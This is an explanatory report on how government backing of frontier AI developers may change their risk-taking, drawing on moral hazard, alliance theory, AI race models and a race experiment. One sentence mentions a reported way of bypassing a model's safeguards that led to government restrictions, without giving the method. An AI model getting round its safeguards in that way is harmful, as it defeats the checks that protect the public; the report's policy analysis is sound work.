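# State backing of AI developers and the risks they take

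## State backing, moral hazard and the comparison with alliances

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions" to help them expand abroad against Chinese rivals. Reuters repeated the report in *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* but could not immediately verify it. The Commerce Department then selected 33 industry groups, led by 19 companies, for federal help in foreign markets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

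A national champion is a company that a government singles out to advance the country's position against foreign rivals. The label is one form of state backing, which includes anything a government does to raise a company's gains or reduce its losses, such as a defence contract, a loan, a purchase of shares or an ambassador's endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on.

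Frontier developers compete to build systems that some of them describe as dangerous. If a government backs one of these companies, the company may accept risks that it would otherwise have declined. The government may also be drawn into the company's disputes, or come to depend on a company that will not do what it asks. Economists have long studied the effect of protection on risk-taking under the name of moral hazard, and scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem in military alliances.

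### Moral hazard and emboldenment

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a cyclist owns a bicycle worth $1,000 and faces a one-in-ten chance that a thief will take it this year. A good lock costs $50 and cuts the chance to one in fifty. Without insurance, the lock saves her $80 in expected losses, so it is worth buying. If she has a policy that pays the full value of a stolen bicycle, that saving goes to the insurer, and she no longer gains by buying the lock, even though her character hasn't changed.

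The effect of insurance on precautions depends heavily on how much of the loss the insurer covers. If the policy pays a quarter, the lock still saves the cyclist $60 and she still buys it. If it pays half, the lock saves her only $40, too little to justify buying it. Some protection may therefore change nothing, and the amount a government puts up is a poor guide to its effect on behavior unless we also know what the precaution costs. Insurers account for this by leaving part of the loss with the customer, charging careless customers more, and sometimes requiring the lock.

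Strictly speaking, state backing creates moral hazard only if it reduces the developer's losses. A contract that adds to a developer's profits without covering any of its losses gives the developer more to gain, but also more to lose if an accident leads the state to end the contract.

Emboldenment is an increase in a party's risk-taking caused by the protection it receives. It overlaps with moral hazard but differs from it, because a party may also grow bolder when a strong backer makes it more likely to win. Causation is the hard part to establish, because governments have reason to back companies that are already ambitious. A company that would have taken the same risks without help has not been emboldened, however reckless it is.

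### Snyder's alliance dilemma

Benson (2013), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, explicitly compared alliances to insurance. Drivers with insurance may take less care on the road, and states with a defence treaty have reason to bargain harder with their neighbours. The classic statement of the problem is Snyder's earlier paper, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). He argued that every member of an alliance must choose how firmly to support its partner, and that fears of abandonment and entrapment pull this choice in opposite directions. He credited both terms to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum.

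One fear in an alliance is entrapment, where a partner draws a state into a dispute the state would not have chosen. The other is abandonment, where a partner the state relies on refuses help, deserts or withdraws support.

Firm support lowers the fear of abandonment, since an ally that trusts the promise has less reason to look for another partner. But it raises the risk of entrapment, because an ally that is sure of help may become more stubborn and aggressive towards its adversary. It also narrows the protector's choice of other partners and reduces its bargaining power over the ally. A protector that has promised little can restrain its ally by threatening to stay out of a fight, but the ally may doubt its word and make other arrangements.

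The usual examples come from the years before the First World War. Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites Austria–Hungary, which relied on German backing when it made humiliating demands of Serbia, even though Russia backed Serbia. In Snyder's account, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, by contrast, feared losing his allies. He could see that the tightening ties between Britain, France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he could do little to reassure Berlin because he feared that France and Russia would desert him if he tried.

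A promise of support can have these effects even if the government gives up nothing to make it. In *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, Robert Trager describes how a commitment emboldens the protégé to take actions that risk conflict, which makes the third party more likely to have to intervene. Trager argues that this danger also makes a statement of support informative to other governments, because it gives a government reason not to make one lightly. If the same holds for companies, a public designation could matter before the government provides any money.

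How often entrapment happens is much disputed. The research organisation RAND, in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, reports that scholars have identified no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. RAND did find that a looser process, entanglement, contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. In those cases the United States wanted to keep its reputation for honouring commitments, or treated an ally's interests as its own. Protected states also do not always grow bolder. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies often help manage a crisis by coordinating policy with their partner and offering the adversary inducements to return to talks.

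Onea's *How to entrap your protector* (2024) disputes the view that strong states can avoid entrapment simply by writing narrow treaties. It focuses on "classic" entrapment, in which a protégé deliberately risks defeat to draw its protector into a conflict that mainly serves the protégé. Onea argues that this is likely to work when the protégé's allegiance gives the protector an advantage over other great powers, and when the arrangement is informal and sets no clear limit on the commitment. The evidence is a single case, the Ottoman Empire's success in drawing in Britain before the Crimean War. Still, both conditions fit a government and its favoured AI developer fairly well, since the government values the developer for its role in a contest with a foreign power and nobody has written down where the support ends.

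### A government and a developer as allies

The dilemma carries over to AI roughly as follows.

| | Military alliance | State backing of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who protects | A stronger state | A government |
| What it promises | Military help if an adversary attacks | Contracts, finance, export licences and diplomatic help, with perhaps an unspoken hope of rescue |
| What the protected party might do | Take a harder line with its adversary | Overspend, cut corners on safety, or expand in ways that alarm other governments |
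| What the protector fears | A war over the ally's interests, or an ally that defects | Paying for the developer's losses or fighting its disputes, or a developer that refuses service or leaves |
| What the protected party fears | Standing alone when the attack comes, or fighting the protector's wars | Losing the support, or having to serve purposes it objects to |

The government and the developer can each be abandoned or entrapped by the other. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. One could describe that dispute as one in which the government feared abandonment and the developer feared entrapment.

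### Where the comparison breaks

The largest difference is that an ally is a sovereign state, while a developer is a company subject to its protector's laws. Snyder's protector can restrain an ally only by threatening to withhold help, whereas a government can regulate its developer, sue it, or requisition what it makes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists several powers that Washington has already used. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. In 2026 the government imposed temporary restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a reported way of bypassing its safeguards, although Anthropic held that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Even on the day of the national-champions story, the Commerce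 Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new restriction in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule aims to stop foreign users from getting round limits on chip sales by using the chips remotely, through data centres in third countries.

These powers ought to weaken moral hazard, just as an insurer does by requiring a lock. But they only restrain a company that expects the government to use them, and officials who have staked a trade policy or a military programme on a developer's success have reasons to be lenient with it. Snyder noticed something similar among states, writing that the stronger ally needs its partner less for its own defence but still has a strategic interest in keeping it out of a rival's hands. Dependence can also push a government towards more control. The Cairo Review predicts that once frontier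 models become central to military operations, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer. Whether dependence leads to more leniency or more control overall is an empirical question.

A second difference is that a protector can usually decide whether to join a reckless ally's fight, whereas a developer's accident may harm the protector's own population before any official has decided anything. This could happen if a model helped an attacker break into hospitals or power companies. The government would then bear much of the loss even if it had never promised to support the developer. Some of the risk that developers impose on the public would therefore exist without state backing and should not be counted as emboldenment. The people who run an AI company also live among the public and could be hurt in a serious accident, so even with state backing they have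 some reason to be careful, just as insured drivers still have reason to avoid injury.

A developer can also have several patrons at once. Anton Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, notes that many foreign governments are relying on OpenAI's programme of country-level deals, which offers them everything from software to large-scale infrastructure. He expects these partners to lobby Washington on the company's behalf if it gets into trouble. Allies can also have several partners, and Snyder thought the dilemma more severe in a world of several great powers than in one of two blocs. By the same logic, a developer with offers from abroad has more leverage over its home government, which has more reason to fear losing it. But the home government has alternatives too. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that needing AI does not mean needing OpenAI. Leicht accepts this in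 principle but doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse.

Finally, no treaty defines what the government has promised AI companies. The companies that Commerce selected gained access to government support, but the terms are loose. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a chosen export package "may receive" introductions to foreign officials, priority in licence reviews and referrals for federal finance. No clause covers what happens if a foreign government bans the product or the company runs out of money. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, describes a similar danger among "quasi-allies", states that are close to the United States but have no defence treaty with it. These states may wrongly believe that the United States will protect them, and so neglect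 their own defences or provoke their adversaries.

I doubt that vagueness favours a state that backs companies, although Snyder held that a weak, ambiguous commitment favours the protector in an alliance.

An ally that doubts its protector is cautious because it needs the protector's help when it is attacked. But a company can raise money now on even a chance of a state rescue, and the government can preserve that chance by staying vague until somebody asks about it in public.

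### Financial, safety and diplomatic risk

When investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke in an interview of a federal "backstop". Sacks ruled out a bailout, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, retreated from the idea. Leicht argues that the expectation of a bailout matters more than a bailout itself, because it reassures lenders and partners and makes officials slower to end their support. He also thinks a rescue is unlikely, because OpenAI employs few people, other firms could take over much of its computing capacity, and the public dislikes AI. His argument is based on incentives, and he does not show that any lender relied on the prospect of a rescue.

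Financial overreach means borrowing and building more than the business can support. It is the risk most like the cyclist's, because the loss is money and a government can take it on by guaranteeing a loan.

A developer takes a safety risk, as distinct from a financial one, when it trains or releases a model with too little testing or guards it too weakly against theft. A loan guarantee covers none of the resulting harm, although it may pay for a faster schedule. The forms of backing that would directly affect safety are legal immunity and an expectation that regulators will not enforce the rules. A government contract could make a developer more careful if the buyer insists on tests and checks them. We can therefore infer little about whether a company tests its models less from evidence that it borrows more freely under state protection.

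A developer may also provoke other governments, and the comparison with alliances fits this risk best. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between an American developer and the government as evidence of containment. It also mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The risk can grow even if the developer acts no more boldly than before, because state backing changes how a rival interprets an ordinary sale. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, American officials are to present the chosen packages to buyers themselves, so a foreign government that objects to such a sale is in a dispute with Washington from the start.

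## What formal models predict about a protected developer

After an accident, a government might cover a developer's losses and continue to back it, or it might cancel everything it had promised. The developer's preferred speed depends heavily on which response it expects. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the size of this effect.

### A worked illustration

A developer chooses a speed, s, from 0 (as careful as it can be) to 1 (as fast as it can go). Speed helps it win a prize worth V, which stands for the profits of leading the market. Its chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.4s, so the slowest developer wins 30% of the time and the fastest 70%. Speed also causes accidents. The chance of a serious one is 0.2s², which is only 0.2% at a speed of 0.1 but 20% at full speed. An accident costs L in total. The state bears a share b of this loss and the developer bears the rest, (1−b)L. The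 developer's expected gain is therefore

V(0.3 + 0.4s) − 0.2s²(1−b)L.

Extra speed adds to the expected prize at a rate of 0.4V and to the expected loss at a rate of 0.4s(1−b)L. The developer does best to speed up until the two rates are equal, which happens at

s = V / [(1−b)L].

If this comes to more than 1, the developer goes at full speed.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and an accident causes a loss of 20. Without state backing, the developer chooses a speed of 0.5, which gives it a 50% chance of winning the prize and a 5% chance of an accident. If the state agrees to bear 40% of the loss, the developer has 12 to lose, so it raises its speed to 0.83 and the accident risk rises to 13.9%. The risk nearly triples because the guarantee makes the developer go two-thirds faster, and the chance of an accident grows with the square of its speed.

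In expectation, this guarantee gains the developer about 0.67 and costs the state 1.11. The state could have given the developer the same benefit for less in cash, without changing the developer's speed. It might still prefer the guarantee if it badly wants the developer to win, because the guarantee raises the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 63%.

The state can also encourage the developer to take more risk without covering any loss. For example, it could promise to place a large order if the developer wins. If this raises the prize from 10 to 15, the developer chooses a speed of 0.75 and the accident risk is 11.3%.

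Now suppose the state bears 40% of the loss, but the developer also holds government contracts worth 8 that it would forfeit after an accident. It has 12 + 8 = 20 to lose, as it did at the start, so it returns to a speed of 0.5 and a risk of 5%. Economists call this kind of stake franchise value, meaning the future profits a company would forfeit if it failed or lost its privileges. If the state offers the contracts but covers none of the loss, the developer has 28 to lose and is more careful than it was without any backing.

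| State backing | Prize | Developer's loss in an accident | Speed chosen | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| State bears 40% of the loss | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Larger prize | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 11.3% |
| State bears 40%, but an accident forfeits contracts worth 8 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| Forfeitable contracts worth 8, no cover | 10 | 28 | 0.36 | 2.6% |

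State backing therefore makes a developer move faster if an accident triggers the support, and more slowly if an accident ends it. If a package contains both kinds of support, the developer becomes more careful only if the contracts it would lose are worth more than the losses the state would cover. If the package also raised the prize from 10 to 15, the state would have to add contracts worth another 10, also forfeited after an accident, to bring the developer's speed back to 0.5.

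### Effects on rivals

A government that favours one developer also changes what the others have to lose. Suppose a second firm faces the same prize of 10 and the same total loss of 20, including 8 from government contracts it would forfeit after an accident. It chooses a speed of 0.5. If the government then moves those contracts to the favoured developer, the second firm has only 12 left to lose, even though the government has promised it nothing. It speeds up to 0.83, and its accident risk rises from 5% to 13.9%.

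The champion now has 28 to lose, so it slows to 0.36. If accidents at the two firms are independent, the chance of at least one accident rises from about 10% to about 16%. Officials who looked only at their champion would conclude that the policy had made AI development safer.

Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Banks without Parachutes*, reached a similar result for banks in a different way. A bank that expects a bailout expands, which intensifies competition for deposits and reduces other banks' margins, giving those banks more reason to take risks. The protected bank itself may take less risk. In the working-paper version, the effect on the protected bank depends on how transparent the banking sector is, but its competitors always take more risk. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, later found much the same pattern in data on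 banks.

A champion with cheap finance could put similar pressure on other AI developers by cutting its prices. But a rival would speed up only if the champion took away proportionally more of what the rival already has than of what it hopes to win, which may not happen. In the illustration, speed depends on the ratio of the prize to the loss, so if the champion's expansion lowers a rival's prize from 10 to 6 and its potential loss from 20 to 12, the rival's speed stays at 0.5.

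### Harm beyond the developer's assets

In the models so far, the developer and the state together pay for everything, but an accident with a very capable model might do far more harm than the developer could pay for. A company is judgment-proof when it causes more harm than its assets can cover. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. Another of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

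Suppose an accident in the illustration does harm worth 200, and the developer has assets worth 20. It still chooses a speed of 0.5 and a risk of 5%, because it can lose no more than before. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would choose a speed of 0.05, and the risk would fall to 0.05%. Its limited assets therefore make the risk a hundred times greater, whereas the state's 40% guarantee nearly tripled it. These ratios come from invented numbers, but they suggest that for the worst accidents, state backing may matter less than the size of the company.

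The effect of a guarantee also depends on which part of the harm it covers. If the state promises to compensate victims for the 180 that the developer cannot pay, the developer has no reason to change its speed, since it was never going to pay that money. If the state promises to protect the developer's own 20, it removes the only financial loss that gave the developer a reason to slow down.

The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so it can avoid liability entirely by complying. Shavell found that this stronger incentive can lead a firm to take proper care even when its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause. If the courts in the illustration set 0.05 as the highest acceptable speed, a developer with 20 to lose would ignore the limit, but one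 with more than 100 to lose would comply, even though 100 is only half the harm.

Forfeitable contracts could therefore give a developer enough to lose that it starts to obey a rule it would otherwise have ignored, which is a bigger change than slowing down slightly. This is an inference from Shavell's result, and it assumes that courts can tell how much care a frontier developer should take, which is much harder than judging whether a driver ran a red light.

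Shavell's analysis of insurance also applies to state guarantees. Insurance weakens a firm's incentive to take care only if the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is. An insurer can easily check that a nuclear plant has a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators. A government that guarantees a developer's losses without inspecting its work can tell even less about how careful the developer is.

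### Catastrophes that no state can cover

A state cannot compensate a developer for a catastrophe that destroys them both, so its backing cannot create moral hazard about that loss. A race can still remove the developer's incentive to be careful about the worst outcomes.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two players who must each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. A catastrophe would harm both players whoever deploys first, so the expected loss from it cancels out when each player compares going first with going second. If going first is worth 10 and going second is worth 2 before subtracting that loss, going first is better by 8 whether the loss is 5 or 500.

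Players in this position may deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the cost of ruin grows. In the simple example, this result holds only if the danger is the same whoever deploys first and the rival will deploy regardless. If a developer's own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, the cost of ruin no longer cancels out when the developer compares deploying with holding back.

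State backing can still affect how a developer treats the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, because it changes the payoffs for arriving first (10) and second (2). The gap between them widens if a government promises its largest contracts to whoever arrives first, and narrows if it also buys from the second developer.

### Promises not to rescue

A government can try to avoid moral hazard by announcing that it will not rescue anyone, as Sacks did when he ruled out a federal bailout of AI companies. Whether a developer believes this depends on what it thinks officials would do once it was in trouble. The economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" to describe firms in socialist economies that could keep losing money because the state covered their losses. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) wrote in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* that economists also apply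 the idea to market economies, and compared it with other problems of commitment over time, where a decision that looks wise in advance stops being attractive when it is time to carry it out.

In the earlier example, the developer stands to win a prize of 10 or lose 20. If the government announces that it will pay nothing after an accident, the developer will not believe it. Officials value the developer's services at 12 and could save it for 8, so they will pay once an accident happens. The developer expects this and still chooses a speed of 0.83, so the announcement prevents none of the extra risk.

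To make its refusal to pay credible, the government would have to make the developer's failure tolerable. If it kept a second supplier ready, for example, losing the first might cost it only 5. It would then refuse to pay 8, and the developer, knowing this, would stay at 0.5. Sacks argues that needing AI does not mean needing OpenAI. If he is right, his refusal would be credible for the same reason.

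Doubt about a rescue reduces its effect but does not eliminate it. A developer that sees an even chance of the state bearing 40% of its loss will act as though the state had agreed to bear 20%. It chooses a speed of 0.63, with an accident risk of 7.8%. A rescue that lenders or managers expect, although no government has promised it, is called an implicit guarantee. Lenders' beliefs matter because lenders can otherwise limit risk-taking. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* explains that creditors who expect a bailout have less reason to monitor a bank or charge it more for taking greater risks.

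Contracts are also harder to take away from a developer whose service the government cannot do without, so the developer may expect to keep them after an accident. With that expectation, the developer in the fourth row of the table would have 12 to lose instead of 20, and the risk would rise from 5% to 13.9% even though the contract still contained a termination clause.

However, a government could rescue a failed developer and keep its models running, but dismiss its managers and leave its shareholders with nothing. If the managers who set the pace of development expect this, the prospect of a rescue gives them little reason to take more risk.

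### Resources and the number of competitors

Models of AI races let each firm's rivals react, which the worked model does not. Tan writes that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that competitive pressure would force states or large companies to sacrifice safety standards for speed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms and their resources affect the result. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety make a catastrophe less likely but delay the firm's arrival at AGI. As more firms divide up the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, and the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI (the conditional risk) rises.

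The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work: a firm that stays out still suffers if a competitor causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

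An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the first AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would give every firm a payoff of −40. Otherwise, the winner gets 10 and the losers get 0. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, and a loser's is −0.3 × 40 = −12. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather win than lose.

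More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the conditional risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. Below that size, extra resources lower the conditional risk because, as UChicago Harris describes it, developers can then spend more on safety alongside capability. Above it, they raise the conditional risk. The same subsidy could therefore make an industry of, say, two firms safer and an industry of six more dangerous. The actual threshold depends on how large the prize is and how dangerous the technology is, which nobody knows precisely.

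This result suggests that giving a developer more computing power or money need not make it more reckless. In the worked illustration, an unconditional grant had no effect because the developer's trade-off between speed and accidents did not depend on its wealth. In this model, a grant can reduce the danger by relieving a shortage that forced the firm to choose between speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

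The soft budget constraint complicates that proposal. With fewer developers, the government has fewer alternatives if one of them fails, and a government with no alternative will find it hard to refuse a rescue. Consolidation could therefore weaken the incentive to race while strengthening each surviving developer's belief that the state will protect it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors study the first effect. Finding out which effect is larger would require a model that also includes rescue.

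They also argue for a cautious public entrant, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. Although another competitor would normally make the race more dangerous, a cautious one could offer a safer route to AGI, and its private competitors might respond by becoming more careful. The authors find a similar response when a private company convincingly commits to slower, safer development, because its rivals then face less pressure to hurry.

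A public project might be better able to make such a commitment, since it need not satisfy investors. But a government that enters to beat a foreign rival has its own reason to hurry, and its project would be another competitor in the race. The authors claim only that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments. Their argument does not directly support backing a private champion, which still has commercial reasons to hurry unless the government attaches conditions to its help.

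### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why developers go faster than they would if they could agree on a pace. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

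His model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers gives a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with a better understanding of how to make it safe. But it also spends longer at each level, which is dangerous in itself. Whether slowing down reduces the total danger depends on which effect is larger.

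Gan then weighs the benefit of one more month of delay against its cost. If all three developers slow down together, none falls behind the others, and the only cost is the delay in profits, which he puts at 0.25% a month. A common rule should therefore keep slowing them down as long as another month cuts the accumulated danger by more than that.

A developer deciding alone will accept another month's delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

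Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three developers, the first part is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, because each developer takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. Gan sets κ at 7.5% a month and π at one half, so the contest adds 7.5%. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what it would be under a common rule.

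The difference in speed is correspondingly large. The racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. These are some of the cases Gan calculates:

| Case | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% |
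| Common rule for all three | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Head start half as valuable | 29.4 | 49% |
| Head start twice as valuable | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers give half of their computing power to capability research, and then set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. The other forces supply only 0.75% of the necessary 8.3%, so the contest would have to supply the rest if developers raced this fast, but the model does not establish that they will.

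Gan's estimate of how much the contest contributes also depends on the order of the calculation. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if he removes it first, but only 39% if he removes the hazard externality first. The average is 65% when he starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. It falls to 44% when he starts from 25%, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. If the starting chance is below about 11.8%, the assumed racing speed can't be an equilibrium however strong the contest is, because the danger is too small to keep developers from going faster.

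The 69-month figure also assumes that AI becomes safer over time as safety knowledge grows. If that knowledge did not grow and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The common rule maximises only the developers' joint profits. It leaves out harm to everyone else, which would favour more caution, and customers' benefits from getting better models sooner, which would favour less.

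Gan partly disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who predict that competitors slow down when a rival commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is relative to the rest of a developer's value, and rivals may even speed up. In his main case, one developer almost stops its capability research, but the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a rule for all developers would bring.

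This is why he is pessimistic about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord does not limit speed, so each developer gains as much as before from going faster, and in the model the race does not slow. Audits might lead companies to put more effort into safety. If all three developers raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. But they would also respond by racing harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

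Gan does not model how well the audits would work. An audit that led a company to postpone a dangerous release would slow it down, even though the Accord has no provisions on speed. The model omits this effect.

### What state backing would change in the race models

Neither of these papers measures the effect of state backing on actual developers. What follows is inference from their equations and results.

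In Gan's model, the effect of public money depends largely on whether it adds to the winner's prize or to the value that every surviving developer keeps. If government support tripled the prize, π would rise from one half to three quarters, which gives an 81% chance of catastrophe in Gan's results. If it instead tripled the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins, π would fall to one quarter and the chance of catastrophe would be about 49%. Steady purchases from several developers could therefore make them safer, while an equally expensive programme that rewarded only the leader would make them more dangerous. As in the worked illustration, steady purchases help because a catastrophe would end them.

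Backing could also make a head start more valuable. If the first developer to reach a given level of capability received the government's data, security clearances and diplomatic support, later developers would find it harder to catch up. Gan's table suggests that doubling the value of a head start would push developers to the fastest pace the model allows. Rules that let agencies switch easily between suppliers would make a head start less valuable.

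Government support can also change the number of competitors, since loans or contracts that keep a weak developer in business add a racer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, they also add resources, which could be good or bad depending on whether the industry has passed the critical size. The national-champions plan would spread help over many companies, but most of them do not train frontier models and so would not count as racers in either model.

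A government that treats frontier AI as a strategic asset will also want to keep it secret, which rules out one of the two ways Gan finds to slow the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the research it shared. Developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common speed rule. But foreign rivals would read the findings too, and a domestic speed rule would not bind them. Gan leaves these rivals out of this model, although they are the main reason governments give for backing a national champion.

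Gan's main results also assume that the competing developers are alike. That assumption no longer holds if a government protects only one of them, and the banking models suggest that the extra risk may then come from the unprotected developers.

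## Experiments, simulation exercises and expert surveys

Models of moral hazard assume that people take more risk when they have less to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came close to testing that assumption for AI in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired strangers online, asked each to play a company in a technology race, and varied the chance that a careless winner would lose everything.

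### How the race worked

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

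Players who chose Unsafe and won or tied the race risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

A government guarantee would also lower a player's expected loss. If a backer promised to refund a third of any loss from a setback, a player in the 90% group would have the same expected loss as one in the 60% group. A refund of eight-ninths would lower it to that of the 10% group. If the theory of loss-sharing is right about how players respond to their own losses, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk is lower.

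### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. About 44% of participants came from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict choices in the race, especially at 90%. To measure this appetite, they first had every player pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

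The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had departed from their model. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The gap of about eight percentage points is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in a regression that controls for age, sex, nationality and risk appetite and allows for paired players influencing each other. In the 10% group, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Some of the gap may therefore be unrelated to the risk of a setback.

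The game's rules help explain why such large changes in risk had so little effect. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under those rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
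| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 10% barely changes the value of that single round, but it makes constant Unsafe play about nine times as valuable. A guarantee to a real developer might similarly have little effect on whether the company takes one shortcut to get ahead, but a large effect on whether it takes shortcuts all the time.

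### The rival's last move

The clearest pattern, which Fernández Domingos and Han found in analyses they had not planned in advance, was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8 for a player who has just chosen Safe. If that player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, the chance would be about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. By comparison, the coefficients for the 60% and 90% groups, relative to the 10% group, are −0.132 and −0.191, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

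The effect is weaker in the preregistered statistical model, where the coefficient is 0.282 and not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

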